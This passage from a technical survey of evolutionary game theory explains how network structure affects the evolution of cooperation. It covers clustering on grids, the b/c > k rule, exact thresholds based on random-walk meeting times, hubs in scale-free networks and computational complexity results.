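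Roca and colleagues traced the effect of grids to clustering, the probability that two neighbours of the same player are also neighbours of each other. Clustering is zero on a grid with four neighbours, 0.4 with six and about 0.43 with eight. With four neighbours, the results resembled those on a random network. With six or eight they differed clearly, most of all in the stag hunt, but hardly at all in the prisoner's dilemma when players updated their strategies by rules that involve chance. Two earlier groups had disagreed about whether clustering matters because the one that found no effect used four neighbours and the one that found an effect used eight.

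Clustering helps players who have just switched to cooperation. On a clustered grid, a new cooperator is next to the player it copied and some of that player's other neighbours, most of whom are probably cooperators, so it earns well from the start and can convert others. On a random network, its other neighbours are no more likely to cooperate than anyone else. Replacing about 1% of a grid's links with random ones preserves most of the clustering, and it left the final outcome almost unchanged, though cooperation spread faster through the random links.

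Selection also has to be strong for the grid to have its full effect. When payoffs only slightly influenced who copied whom, the outcomes were much closer to those of a mixed population. Roca and colleagues concluded that general laws for games on grids are unlikely, and that anyone studying a practical case must model its particular game, copying rule and network.

### Blocks and stars

Some cooperators survive even where their clusters can no longer grow. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) looked for the patterns that let them survive. He ran "copy the best" 1,000 times at each of 24 values of T, on a 100 × 100 grid with eight neighbours and on a random network of the same size and degree. Half of the players cooperated at the start, all players updated at the same time, and no one played against themselves.

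If cells do not play against themselves, a cooperator deep inside a block scores 8 instead of 9, and one on a straight edge scores 5 instead of 6. Both types can therefore spread when a defector's payoff against a cooperator is between 1.6 and 5/3, instead of between 1.8 and 2. The results after 100 rounds reflect this shift.

| Temptation T | Cooperators on the grid | Cooperators on the random network |
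|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| 1.15 | 88.2% | 63.5% |
| 1.45 | 88.0% | 19.0% |
| 1.60 | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.65 | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| 1.70 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1.80 | 0.005% | 0.4% |

Cooperators don't take over the whole grid even at T = 1, because thin lines of defectors remain between groups of cooperators. A defector in a line one cell wide touches six cooperators and scores 6, while the cooperators beside it score 5, so it doesn't switch. Those cooperators don't switch either, because the cooperators behind them score 8.

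When T is above 5/3, the only cooperators left are in solid rectangles of at least 3 × 3. In the smallest of these, the central player scores 8 and touches every other cooperator. The best-placed defector outside scores 3T, so the block survives until T reaches 8/3, but it cannot grow, because the players at the middle of its sides score only 5. Such blocks rarely form by chance, and at T = 1.70 fewer than one run in four still contained one.

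Segovia-Martin concludes that cooperation collapses near 5/3 because irregular clusters stop growing, while solid blocks can expand until that point. This explanation fits the scores, but 100 rounds are too few to tell whether the clusters seen between 1.6 and 5/3 were still growing slowly or had reached the endless turnover that Nowak and May described.

On the random network, blocks cannot form, and cooperation survives in stars, where one cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours. The central player scores 8. A defector next to one of the outer players usually has no other cooperating neighbour and scores only T, so the outer players keep copying the centre. In principle, a complete star could survive any T below 8. Stars and blocks both depend on players always copying the best scorer in reach, the only rule under which Roca and colleagues found much cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

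## Equal numbers of neighbours: the rule that b/c must exceed k

If payoffs only slightly change who gets copied, chance breaks up blocks and stars of cooperators, but it becomes simple enough to calculate whether selection favours cooperation. In 2006 Ohtsuki and colleagues did this calculation for networks in which everyone has k neighbours. They found that selection favours cooperation if b/c is greater than k, even though the players have no memory or reputations.

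The model combines the donation game with weak selection and death-birth updating, under which neighbours compete for the place of an individual that has died. Suppose a vacant place has four neighbours, two cooperators with a payoff of 6 and two defectors with a payoff of 5. With δ = 0.01, their fitnesses are 1.05 and 1.04, so a cooperator's offspring takes the place with probability 50.24%. Selection favours cooperation if many such small advantages raise a lone cooperator's fixation probability above 1/N.

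The same process can describe learning. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010), death stands for a person deciding to reconsider their strategy. The person then copies a neighbour's strategy, preferring successful ones.

### Players in a ring

The simplest case is a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. Offspring always settle next to their parent, so a lone cooperator's descendants form a single unbroken block, which can change only at its two ends. At either end of a long block, the boundary can move only when the last cooperator or the first defector dies.

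- If the defector next to the block dies, the last cooperator competes with the next defector along. The cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and pays for two, so it earns b − 2c. The defector earns 0.
- If the last cooperator dies, the cooperator behind it competes with the defector next to the block. The cooperator earns 2b − 2c and the defector earns b.

In both cases the cooperator's advantage is b − 2c, so the block tends to grow if b/c is greater than 2. The running example, with b = 3 and c = 1, meets this condition.

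### One extra cooperating neighbour

When players have more than two neighbours, a cooperator's descendants split into scattered patches with too many possible shapes to track. Pair approximation, a method from mathematical ecology, tracks only the share x of cooperators and how often cooperators are neighbours. It assumes that the strategies of a player's neighbours are independent of one another once the player's own strategy is known. This holds exactly only in an infinite network without loops, where a route can return to its start only by retracing its steps.

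Let q_C be the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q_D the chance that a given neighbour of a defector cooperates. Weak selection changes x very slowly, but q_C and q_D change even without selection, because offspring live next to their parents. They settle long before x has changed noticeably, so we can calculate them without considering the game.

Without the game, a random neighbour's offspring fills each vacant place. The number of links between two cooperators then changes in two ways.

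- When a cooperator replaces a defector, one of its neighbours is its parent, which certainly cooperates. The other k − 1 were neighbours of a defector, so each cooperates with probability q_D. The network gains 1 + (k − 1)q_D links between cooperators on average.
- When a defector replaces a cooperator, its parent is a defector. The other k − 1 neighbours were neighbours of a cooperator, so the network loses (k − 1)q_C such links on average.

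Both replacements are equally common, because each requires a cooperator and a defector to be neighbours, one of which dies while the other fills its place. Gains and losses therefore balance when

(k − 1)q_C = 1 + (k − 1)q_D.

Among k − 1 of its neighbours, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator than a defector does. If k = 4 and half of the population cooperates, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's.

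Now suppose that a cooperator and a defector compete for the same vacant place. The individual that died was a neighbour of both. If it cooperated, it gave b to each of them, so its help makes no difference to the comparison. Counting only the help from the other k − 1 neighbours, the payoffs are

- cooperator: b(k − 1)q_C − ck,
- defector: b(k − 1)q_D.

The difference in payoff is b − ck, so the cooperator does better if b/c is greater than k. Each additional neighbour costs a cooperator another c, but a cooperator still has only one more cooperating neighbour than a defector. With k = 4, c = 1 and half the population cooperating, the cooperator gets 6 and the defector 5 if b = 5, but the cooperator gets 2 and the defector 3 if b = 3. The running example therefore favours cooperation on a ring, breaks even with three neighbours and favours defection with four.

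The share of cooperators, x, changes at a rate proportional to (b − ck)x(1 − x), compared with −c·x(1 − x) in a mixed population. If b/c is above k, cooperators therefore tend to increase, whatever their share, until they take over.

Selection can oppose cooperators even when they earn more than defectors on average. Over all k neighbours, a cooperator has k/(k − 1) more cooperating neighbours than a defector, so its average payoff is higher once b/c exceeds k − 1. With four neighbours and b/c = 3.5, cooperators earn more on average, but selection still opposes them. This is because two rivals for a vacant place share one neighbour, the individual that died, so a cooperator has more cooperating neighbours than a defector only among the remaining k − 1.

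Ohtsuki and colleagues derived a condition for any game with two choices as well. On a large network, selection favours the takeover of a lone cooperator if

(k² + 2k + 1)R + (2k² − 2k − 1)S > (k² − k + 1)T + (2k² + k − 1)P.

In the rowing game with a cost of 5, the payoffs are R = 3, S = −3, T = 2 and P = 0, so rowing gives the higher payoff only when more than 75% of the population rows. That threshold is too high for a lone rower to succeed in a large mixed population. On a network where everyone has two or three neighbours, a lone rower is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population, but with four neighbours it is not.

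### Who competes for the vacant place

Under birth-death updating, an offspring replaces one of its parent's neighbours, so the rivals at the edge of a cluster are a cooperator and the defector next to it. Among their other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both receive the same help on average, and only the cooperator pays a cost, ck. On a ring, the last cooperator earns b − 2c and the defector beside it earns b. Selection therefore opposes cooperation however large b is, as in a mixed population. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, proved that this holds for every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors on a network with equal degrees.

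The same subtraction applies to pairwise comparison, where an individual compares itself with one neighbour, because these two are also adjacent.

Under imitation updating, an individual may also keep its own strategy, so its own payoff counts too. On a ring, the defector beside a block of cooperators earns b, while its cooperating neighbour earns b − 2c and its defecting neighbour earns 0. The defector is more likely than chance to adopt cooperation if the cooperator earns more than the average of the three, which requires b > 4c. In general, b/c must exceed k + 2. The extra 2 arises because defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators there and so are less likely to switch.

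| Update rule | Who competes | Condition for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | the neighbours of a vacant place | b/c > k |
| Imitation | the neighbours and the present occupant | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death | adjacent individuals | never met |

A person who gives some weight to their current strategy's success when reconsidering it follows the imitation rule, not the death-birth rule. Applying these results to a real population therefore requires knowing how strategies spread in it, as well as how many neighbours each individual has. In a model by van Baalen and Rand, which Ohtsuki and colleagues discuss, some places are empty, and a few cooperators can invade if b/c is greater than k²/(k − 1), or 5.33 with four neighbours. That condition covers only whether rare cooperators begin to increase, while the fixation probability also depends on whether they go on to replace every defector.

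### Simulations and the exact threshold

Because pair approximation ignores loops, Ohtsuki and colleagues tested their rule by simulation. They placed one cooperator at random among 99 or 499 defectors, set δ to 0.01 and ran the process until only one type remained. They estimated each fixation probability from a million runs, generating a new network every thousand runs. They used rings on which each player was linked to its nearest neighbours on both sides; triangular, hexagonal and square grids; random networks with equal degrees; and two kinds of network with unequal degrees. The average number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 10.

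The simulations agreed well with the rule, even on grids, which are full of loops. But b/c had to be somewhat greater than k before a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population rose above 1/N. The gap between the required b/c and k was larger in the smaller population, and largest on networks with unequal degrees and an average of ten neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues concluded that the rule gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one.

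The population size explains much of this gap. In a population of N individuals with k neighbours each, the exact threshold under weak selection and death-birth updating is

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With N = 100 and k = 4, this is 98/23, or about 4.26.

| Neighbours k | N = 100 | N = 500 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.05 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.23 | 8.01 |
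| 10 | 12.25 | 10.38 | 10.02 |

The formula comes from calculating how long players at different distances have different strategies when the game has no effect. The process starts with one cooperator in a random place and ends when only one type is left. According to *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022), two neighbours differ for an expected N − 1 steps. Players two random links apart differ for an expected N − 2 steps, including cases where the second link leads back to the start. For three links, the expected number is N + N/k − 3. With N = 100 and k = 4, these numbers are 99, 98 and 122.

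A cooperator's rivals for a vacant place are two links away, and the rivals' neighbours are three links away. The cooperator therefore bears the cost c in 98 steps when its rival does not. It also receives help from a given neighbour in 122 − 99 = 23 more steps than its rival. Cooperation has a net benefit if 23b > 98c, so b/c must exceed 98/23 ≈ 4.26.

Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved this threshold for every connected network where all players have the same number of neighbours. The effects are small in Chen's formula. With N = 100, k = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about 1.03% if b = 5 and 0.94% if b = 3. Under imitation updating, the exact threshold for 100 players with four neighbours is 6.56 instead of 6.

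The threshold stays the same if several cooperators start in random places, but deliberate placement can change it. Chen and colleagues found that a second cooperator next to the first lowers the threshold if N is greater than 2k, although adding further cooperators sometimes raises it. On some small networks, selection can never favour a lone cooperator but can favour a well-placed group. As the network grows, the threshold approaches k for every arrangement.

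Players may also meet some neighbours more often than others. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) showed in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* that if everyone divides their interactions in the same proportions, k in the formula becomes an effective number of neighbours, equal to 1 divided by the sum of the squared proportions. Suppose everyone has four neighbours and has 70% of their interactions with one and 10% with each of the others. The sum is 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9, so in a large population selection would favour cooperation in the running example.

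### When harming others pays

If each player has exactly N/2 neighbours, the denominator of the exact formula is zero and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour a lone cooperator. With more neighbours than that, the threshold is negative. Allen and colleagues interpret a negative threshold as support for spite, paying a cost c to reduce someone else's payoff. Selection favours spite if the harm divided by the cost is greater than the threshold's absolute value.

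A triangle of three players has a threshold of −2. Suppose one player gives up c per victim to take h from each of the other two. The spiteful player loses 2c in total, and the others lose h each. If one of the others dies, the spiteful player competes for the vacant place with the survivor, whom it has also harmed, and has the advantage if h is greater than 2c. In a population of 100 where everyone is linked to everyone else, the threshold is −99, so h must be greater than 99c.

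### Loops and the limits of weak selection

Chen described the original derivation as clever but not rigorous. In *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations* (2011), Cox, Durrett and Perkins proved the rule for infinite grids of three or more dimensions when selection is weak. Chen's proof for finite networks shows that the threshold in the donation game depends only on N and k, so loops such as triangles do not change it. Clustering, a measure of how common triangles are, mattered in the simulations by Roca and colleagues, but its full effect required strong selection, which Chen's theorem does not cover.

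The size of the error in Chen's formula depends on the network, so some networks require weaker selection than others for the formula to be accurate. The order of the approximations can matter too. *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* (2014) reports that the condition for a strategy's success depends on whether δ becomes very small before or after N becomes very large. In Allen and colleagues' simulations of 100 players on networks with unequal degrees, the weak-selection theory remained highly accurate when cooperating cost 2.5% of fitness, the cost measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

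For other games, weak-selection predictions can differ sharply from results on grids under strong selection, when payoffs matter a great deal. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) restates Ohtsuki and Nowak's replicator equation for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, half of a mixed population cooperates. With four neighbours each, the equation predicts 90% cooperators under death-birth updating and 50% under birth-death updating. Hauert and Doebeli found fewer cooperators on a grid than in a mixed population when the cost was moderate. Part of this contrast comes from the copying rule, but selection strength matters too. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) concludes that weak and strong selection often have opposite effects on the same game.

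### Strong selection

The effect of strong selection can be calculated exactly on a ring. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak, 2017) lets the intensity of selection grow without limit, so that the fitter of two competing individuals always wins. Under death-birth updating, a lone mutant cannot spread if it earns less against residents than they earn against each other. A lone cooperator earns −2c and the defectors that compete with it earn 0, so it dies out however large b is.

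The condition b/c > 2 still matters on a ring if several cooperators start side by side. When it holds, the transition probabilities imply that a block of three or more cooperators never shrinks and grows until only two defectors remain. If one of those defectors dies, the other takes its place, because it earns b from its cooperating neighbour while the competing cooperator earns only b − 2c. The population therefore stays in this state for ever. Under weak selection, by contrast, chance eventually removes one of the two types.

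Less is certain about larger networks. Wu, Fu and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*, proved that when winners always take over, the population eventually repeats a fixed cycle of arrangements or stops changing almost everywhere. This holds for any network and a large class of games. They explain Nowak and May's carpet patterns as a very long phase before this happens, prolonged by the highly symmetrical starting arrangement. Selection strength can also reverse the effect of a network's structure. *Community structure benefits the fixation of cooperation under strong selection* (2014) reports that tightly knit communities in a network of 379 collaborators made cooperators more likely to take over under strong selection but less likely under weak selection.

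No formula like b/c > k is likely to cover the general case. A network of 100 players has about 10³⁰ possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors, and an exact calculation without shortcuts has to consider them all. McAvoy and Allen (2019) showed in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* that, under weak selection, the amount of computation grows only as a power of the population size instead of exponentially.

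Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016), in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, proved that without weak selection it is NP-hard to decide whether a lone mutant has any chance of taking over. They studied games with any payoffs on any network under birth-death updating, with an individual's fitness equal to its total payoff, or to zero if that is negative. A fast general method for deciding whether the mutant can take over would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, such as finding values that make a long logical formula true. The proof turns each such formula into a network that a mutant can take over only if the formula can be made true. Estimating the mutant's chance is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such problems.

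These proofs concern the worst cases among all games and networks, and many of the networks are highly artificial. In *Complexity of Spatial Games*, Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2022) studied a case closer to Nowak and May's model, the prisoner's dilemma on parts of a grid where every player copies its highest-scoring neighbour. They showed that it is PSPACE-hard to determine whether one arrangement ever leads to another, or how common a strategy is on average over time. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-hardness is a stronger condition than NP-hardness.

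## Unequal numbers of neighbours: hubs, and an exact formula for any network

The rule that b/c must exceed k applies only if everyone has the same number of neighbours. In real populations a few individuals, called hubs, often have far more contacts than the rest. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated social dilemmas on networks with hubs and found much more cooperation than on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

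They used scale-free networks, which grow one player at a time. Each newcomer links to a fixed number of existing players and is more likely to pick those who already have many links. If every newcomer makes two links, the average degree is about four, but a few early players end up with dozens of neighbours. Players with 2k neighbours are about one eighth as common as players with k neighbours.

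### Hubs that win imitators

These simulations use Nowak and May's payoffs: 1 for mutual cooperation, T for a defector who meets a cooperator, and otherwise 0. Players add up their payoffs from all their neighbours. Each then picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, may copy its strategy. The probability of copying is the difference in payoff divided by the product of T and the larger of the two players' degrees. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku repeated this set-up in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) and found that cooperators dominated at every T between 1 and 2.

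At first, neighbours tend to copy a hub whether it cooperates or defects. Suppose T is 1.5 and two hubs, one cooperating and one defecting, each have 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators. The defecting hub earns 37.5 and the cooperating hub 25, while a player with four neighbours can earn at most 6. As each hub's neighbours copy it, the defecting hub's payoff falls towards 0 and the cooperating hub's rises towards 50. If the defecting hub then compares itself with the cooperating one, it switches to cooperation with a probability of 50/75, or two thirds, and its neighbours follow.

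Hubs rarely compare themselves with each other, so this can take a long time. In one run at T = 1.5, the last defecting hub switched after about 16,000 rounds of updating, and cooperation then rose sharply. Santos and colleagues (2006) found that greater inequality in the number of neighbours favoured cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt.

### What another contact is worth

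A hub in this model earns a high payoff because every contact adds to its total or at worst leaves it unchanged. The result depends on this assumption. Szolnoki and colleagues tested it by mixing two ways of calculating payoffs, the sum over all neighbours and the average per neighbour. As they gave more weight to the average, cooperation declined steadily. With averages alone, cooperators almost died out above T = 1.2, much as they do when everyone has the same number of neighbours.

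If T is 1.5 and payoffs are averaged over neighbours, a cooperating hub surrounded by 50 cooperators earns 1, while a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 1.5. If the payoff is instead 90% average and 10% sum, the hub earns 5.9 and the defector 1.95. So in the simulations, cooperators occupied most of the hubs until the weight of the sum was almost zero, even when most ordinary players defected. With averages alone, strategies spread from players with few neighbours to the hubs, which changed strategy too often to remain cooperators.

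Contacts can also be costly to maintain. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, subtracted a fixed cost h from the payoff of every game. This makes no difference when everyone has the same number of neighbours, because everyone loses the same amount. On a scale-free network, hubs lose the most. Suppose h is 1 and half of everyone's neighbours cooperate. A cooperating hub with 50 neighbours then earns 25 − 50 = −25, while a cooperator with four neighbours earns 2 − 4 = −2, so the hub copies its less connected neighbours.

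Masuda compared scale-free networks with random networks of equal degree, each with 5,000 players and eight neighbours on average. At h = 0.3, the scale-free networks had more cooperators only if T was at most 1.4. At h = 0.6 the limit was 1.1, and at h = 1 they had no advantage. Above about h = 2, half of the players still cooperated after 5,000 generations, but only because half had cooperated at the start and players with few neighbours rarely changed strategy.

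Averaging might overcorrect, since well-connected people usually do earn more. Xie, Shi and Lin (2017) make this objection in *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation* and propose limiting how many neighbours a player can meet per round instead. With a limit of four, scale-free networks had far fewer cooperators than a ring where everyone has four neighbours. Raising the limit increased cooperation. Cooperation was also higher when players picked partners at random than when they preferred well-connected ones, because hubs that mostly met other hubs often defected.

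According to *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), cooperation falls with the average number of neighbours if players sum their payoffs and rises with it if they average them, so the difference between the two methods shrinks as the network gets denser. Studies of grids could ignore the choice because, as Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, when every player has k neighbours, summing instead of averaging only makes selection k times as strong.

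### Good and bad positions

A mutant's position affects its chance of taking over the network even if payoffs have no effect. Consider three players in a row. Under death-birth updating, the middle player fills the vacancy whenever an end player dies, while the two end players compete to fill the middle place when the middle player dies. A mutant in the middle takes over with probability 1/2 and a mutant at an end with probability 1/4. Under birth-death updating, the offspring of either end player always replaces the middle player, so the ranking is reversed, and a mutant takes over with probability 1/5 from the middle and 2/5 from either end. The average over the three positions is 1/N = 1/3 under both rules.

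This average assumes that mutants are equally likely to start anywhere. If they arise among newborns, they start most often where births are most frequent. Under birth-death updating, two thirds of births occur in the middle place, which is also the worst place for a mutant. Maciejewski and colleagues therefore caution that the usual comparison with 1/N can mislead on unequal networks.

*Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) uses an approximation to extend the equal-degree rule to networks with unequal degrees. If a cooperator pays c for each neighbour it helps, b/c must exceed the average degree. If it instead pays one fixed cost and divides one fixed benefit among its neighbours, b/c must exceed the harmonic mean of the degrees, an average that gives more weight to small numbers. In a population where half of the players have two neighbours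 and half have ten, the first threshold is 6 and the second is about 3.3. Because the approximation uses only degrees, it gives the same threshold for two networks with the same degrees, even if their links differ.

### Meeting times

Allen and colleagues found an exact threshold for any network under weak selection. Their main model uses death-birth updating and averaged payoffs. The threshold depends on how long two random walkers take to meet.

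Place two walkers on different positions. At each step, one of the two, picked at random, moves to a random neighbouring position, and the process stops when they meet. Now let the walkers start at the two ends of a short random walk, whose own starting point is chosen in proportion to degree. The expected meeting time is t₁ if this short walk has one step, t₂ if it has two and t₃ if it has three. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is

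(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

Each walker traces an individual's ancestors backwards in time. Without selection, every individual inherits its strategy from a parent in a neighbouring position, which inherited it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so the line of ancestors moves over the network at random. Once the lines of two individuals have merged, the two must have the same strategy.

The expected meeting time also equals the expected number of steps during which the two individuals have different strategies, if a single mutant starts in a random place. Only two in every N deaths affect one of the two lines, so in the population the lines take N/2 times as many steps to merge as the walkers take to meet. But while the lines are separate, the two individuals differ only if one line leads back to the original mutant, which has probability 2/N, and this cancels the factor of N/2.

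The formula extends the count used to find the exact threshold for equal degrees. A cooperator must earn more on average than its rivals for a vacant place. These rivals are two steps away, so the cooperator's extra cost is proportional to c·t₂. The extra help it receives is proportional to b(t₃ − t₁), because its own neighbours are one step away and its rivals' neighbours are three steps away.

The triangle is the easiest network to work out in full.

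- Two walkers on different corners meet in the next step with probability 1/2. If they don't, they are again on different corners, so the expected meeting time is 2. A one-step walk always ends on a different corner, so t₁ = 2.
- A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/2, where the meeting time is 0. So t₂ = 1/2 × 2 = 1.
- A three-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/4. So t₃ = 3/4 × 2 = 1.5.

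The threshold is 1/(1.5 − 2) = −2, so selection can favour spite but not cooperation.

Four players in a row provide a second check. Solving the equations for the walkers gives these expected meeting times.

| Starting positions | Expected meeting time |
|---|---|
| An end player and its neighbour | 15/7 |
| The two middle players | 23/7 |
| Two players with one between them | 32/7 |
| The two end players | 39/7 |

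A one-step walk is equally likely to use each of the three links, so t₁ = (15/7 + 23/7 + 15/7)/3 = 53/21. A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 2/3 and otherwise ends two links away, so t₂ = 32/21. The start and end of a three-step walk are joined by an outer link with probability 1/2, joined by the middle link with probability 5/12, and at opposite ends of the row with probability 1/12, so t₃ = 61/21. The threshold is therefore 32/(61 − 53) = 4, more than twice the average of 1.5 neighbours.

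Of the six connected networks of four players, only the row can favour cooperation. Of the 853 connected networks of seven players, 400 can.

### Stars and how to repair them

In a star, one hub is linked to all the other players, called leaves, which have no other links. Every random walk alternates between the hub and a leaf, so walks of one and three steps both connect the hub with a leaf. Therefore t₃ equals t₁, and no finite benefit favours cooperation. The approximation based on average degree fails badly here, because players in a star average slightly fewer than two neighbours.

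Joining two stars with a single link changes this. The table shows the thresholds for stars with many leaves.

| Network | Threshold (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| One star | none |
| Star with its leaves also linked in pairs | 8 |
| Star with its leaves also linked in a ring (a wheel) | 7.7 |
| Two stars, a leaf of one linked to the hub of the other | 3 |
| Two stars, a leaf of one linked to a leaf of the other | 2.8 |
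| Two stars, linked at their hubs | 2.5 |
| Many stars, with every hub linked to every other hub | close to 1.5 |

The meeting times show where the 2.5 comes from. Let each star have n leaves, where n is large. Two players in different stars have different strategies for about 2n steps, because a line of ancestors rarely crosses from one star to the other. A random walk uses the joining link about once in 2n steps, so each step of a walk adds about 1 to the average meeting time. Within a star, the meeting time is 5 for the hub and a leaf and 6 for two leaves. This gives

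- t₁ = 5 + 1 = 6,
- t₂ = 3 + 2 = 5, because half of the two-step walks within a star return to their start,
- t₃ = 5 + 3 = 8.

The threshold is 5/(8 − 6) = 2.5. A single star lacks the last term in each sum, so t₃ is no larger than t₁. With only one leaf per star, the two joined stars form the row of four players, and the exact formula for any number of leaves again gives a threshold of 4.

Allen and colleagues also derived a version of the formula for payoffs summed, rather than averaged, over neighbours. For two stars joined at their hubs, the threshold approaches 1 as the number of leaves grows if payoffs are summed, and 2.5 if they are averaged. A single star cannot favour cooperation under either version. The simulations of scale-free networks also showed an advantage for summed payoffs, although under strong selection.

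### A survey of networks

Allen and colleagues used the formula to calculate the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, generated by ten methods. On 71% of them, selection could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough. On the rest, the threshold was negative. Every positive threshold was above the network's average degree, whereas many joined stars have a threshold of 1.5 and an average degree of 2.

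Cooperation became harder as network density increased, and eventually impossible. But networks with the same average degree had very different thresholds, and even two networks whose players have the same degrees can differ. Earlier work had proposed the average degree of a random player's neighbour as the threshold. This was a reasonable guide for many networks but was often far from the true value.

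The strongest support for cooperation came from close ties between pairs. Suppose that 100 people all interact with one another, but each has a partner whom they meet w times as often as anyone else. The threshold is

(w − 2 + N)² / ((w − 2)² − N),

so cooperation is possible only if w is above 12. If w = 100, the partner accounts for about half of a person's interactions and the threshold is 4.1. As w grows further, the threshold approaches 1, the lowest value possible.

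Subdividing a population has a similar effect. If 100 individuals are split equally among islands, and each interacts with everyone on their own island but only very rarely with outsiders, the threshold is 2,401 for two islands of 50, 10.8 for ten islands of ten, and 1 for fifty islands of two.

Pairs help cooperation because the partners choose each other. For each person, let p be the probability that a partner they pick would pick them back. In large networks where interactions are sufficiently local, the threshold is 1 divided by a weighted average of p. If everyone has k neighbours and meets them equally often, p is 1/k, so the threshold is k, which is the familiar rule.

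This also affects how biologists should record animal networks. Over time, a Grevy's zebra or Asiatic wild ass associates with many members of its population. A network of every observed association is so dense that it behaves like a mixed population, but one that gives most weight to preferred companions can promote cooperation.

### Effective degree

People with many contacts may spend very little time with each. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, studied networks where everyone has the same total interaction time but divides it differently, so each individual has its own effective number of neighbours. In a large population under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds the network's effective degree, which is a weighted harmonic mean of these numbers.

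Small numbers dominate a harmonic mean, so a group whose members have few neighbours can keep the effective degree of a whole population low. Suppose half of a large population lives on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, and the other half in a group where everyone meets everyone, with only rare contact between the halves. As the population grows, the average number of neighbours grows without limit, but the effective degree approaches 4, the harmonic mean of 2 and infinity.

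Dividing time unequally among neighbours can also offset the effect of a hub. On a wheel where players meet all their neighbours equally often, the threshold is 7.7. If the hub's contacts are so brief that it spends no more total time interacting than anyone else, the effective degree approaches 2. In a random network of 30 players with an average of 5.6 neighbours, dividing time in suitable proportions lowered the effective degree to about 2.5.

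### Hubs that change slowly

When everyone is equally likely to reconsider their strategy and payoffs are averaged, hubs are a weak point for cooperation. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, explain this with two joined stars. To take over, cooperators must occupy one hub, spread to its leaves, then do the same in the other star. If a hub copies a single defecting leaf before all its leaves cooperate, cooperators lose much of this progress.

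Meng and colleagues let players update at different rates in networks of about 100 players with six neighbours on average. With equal rates, a scale-free network had the highest threshold of the four network types tested, and a regular grid had the lowest. When each player's rate was 1 divided by its number of neighbours, the order reversed, and the scale-free network's threshold fell below the average degree. When hubs updated more often than others, scale-free networks did even worse than with equal rates.

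A hub that rarely reconsiders its strategy keeps cooperating long enough for its neighbours to copy it. Cooperators then have more than the one extra cooperating neighbour they have on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

The threshold is still t₂/(t₃ − t₁), but a walker now leaves each position at the rate at which that player updates. For two joined stars with many leaves, making the hubs update slowly lowers the threshold from 2.5 to nearly 1. Meng and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that searches for the update rates that give the lowest threshold on any given network.

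### Birth-death updating and other extensions

Birth-death updating never favours cooperation on networks of equal degrees, or on any network with equal interaction times. Allen, Lippner and Nowak left open whether it could if these times were unequal. Chowdhury (2026) proved that it can in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*. Under weak selection and averaged payoffs, any network of at least six players that contains a path through all of them has some pattern of contact times that favours cooperation at any b/c above 1.

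The proof relies on protected players. A protected player sends most of its offspring to a neighbour that almost always sends its own offspring elsewhere, so others rarely replace the protected player. Its neighbours come to share its strategy, forming a group. In a row of six, two such groups of three can form. A cooperating group then earns b − c per member and competes with a defecting group that earns 0, so selection acts between groups instead of between neighbours.

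This requires extreme differences in contact time. In a row of five players, b/c must exceed 7 even with the best possible pattern of contact times, and if mutants arise among newborns, no pattern favours cooperation. Without differences in contact time, no connected network of three to eight players favours cooperation under birth-death updating.

Researchers have extended the random-walk method to other kinds of network. *Evolution of cooperation with asymmetric social interactions* (2021) gives the threshold for networks with one-way links, where A can help B but B cannot help A. It also covers cases where helping takes place on one network and strategies spread on another. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) gives a formula of the same form for networks that switch between several arrangements.

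In the donation game, an individual's payoff is a simple sum of costs and benefits, so the meeting times of two walkers are enough. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) derives the fixation probability for any game with two players and two choices, which also requires the meeting times of three walkers.

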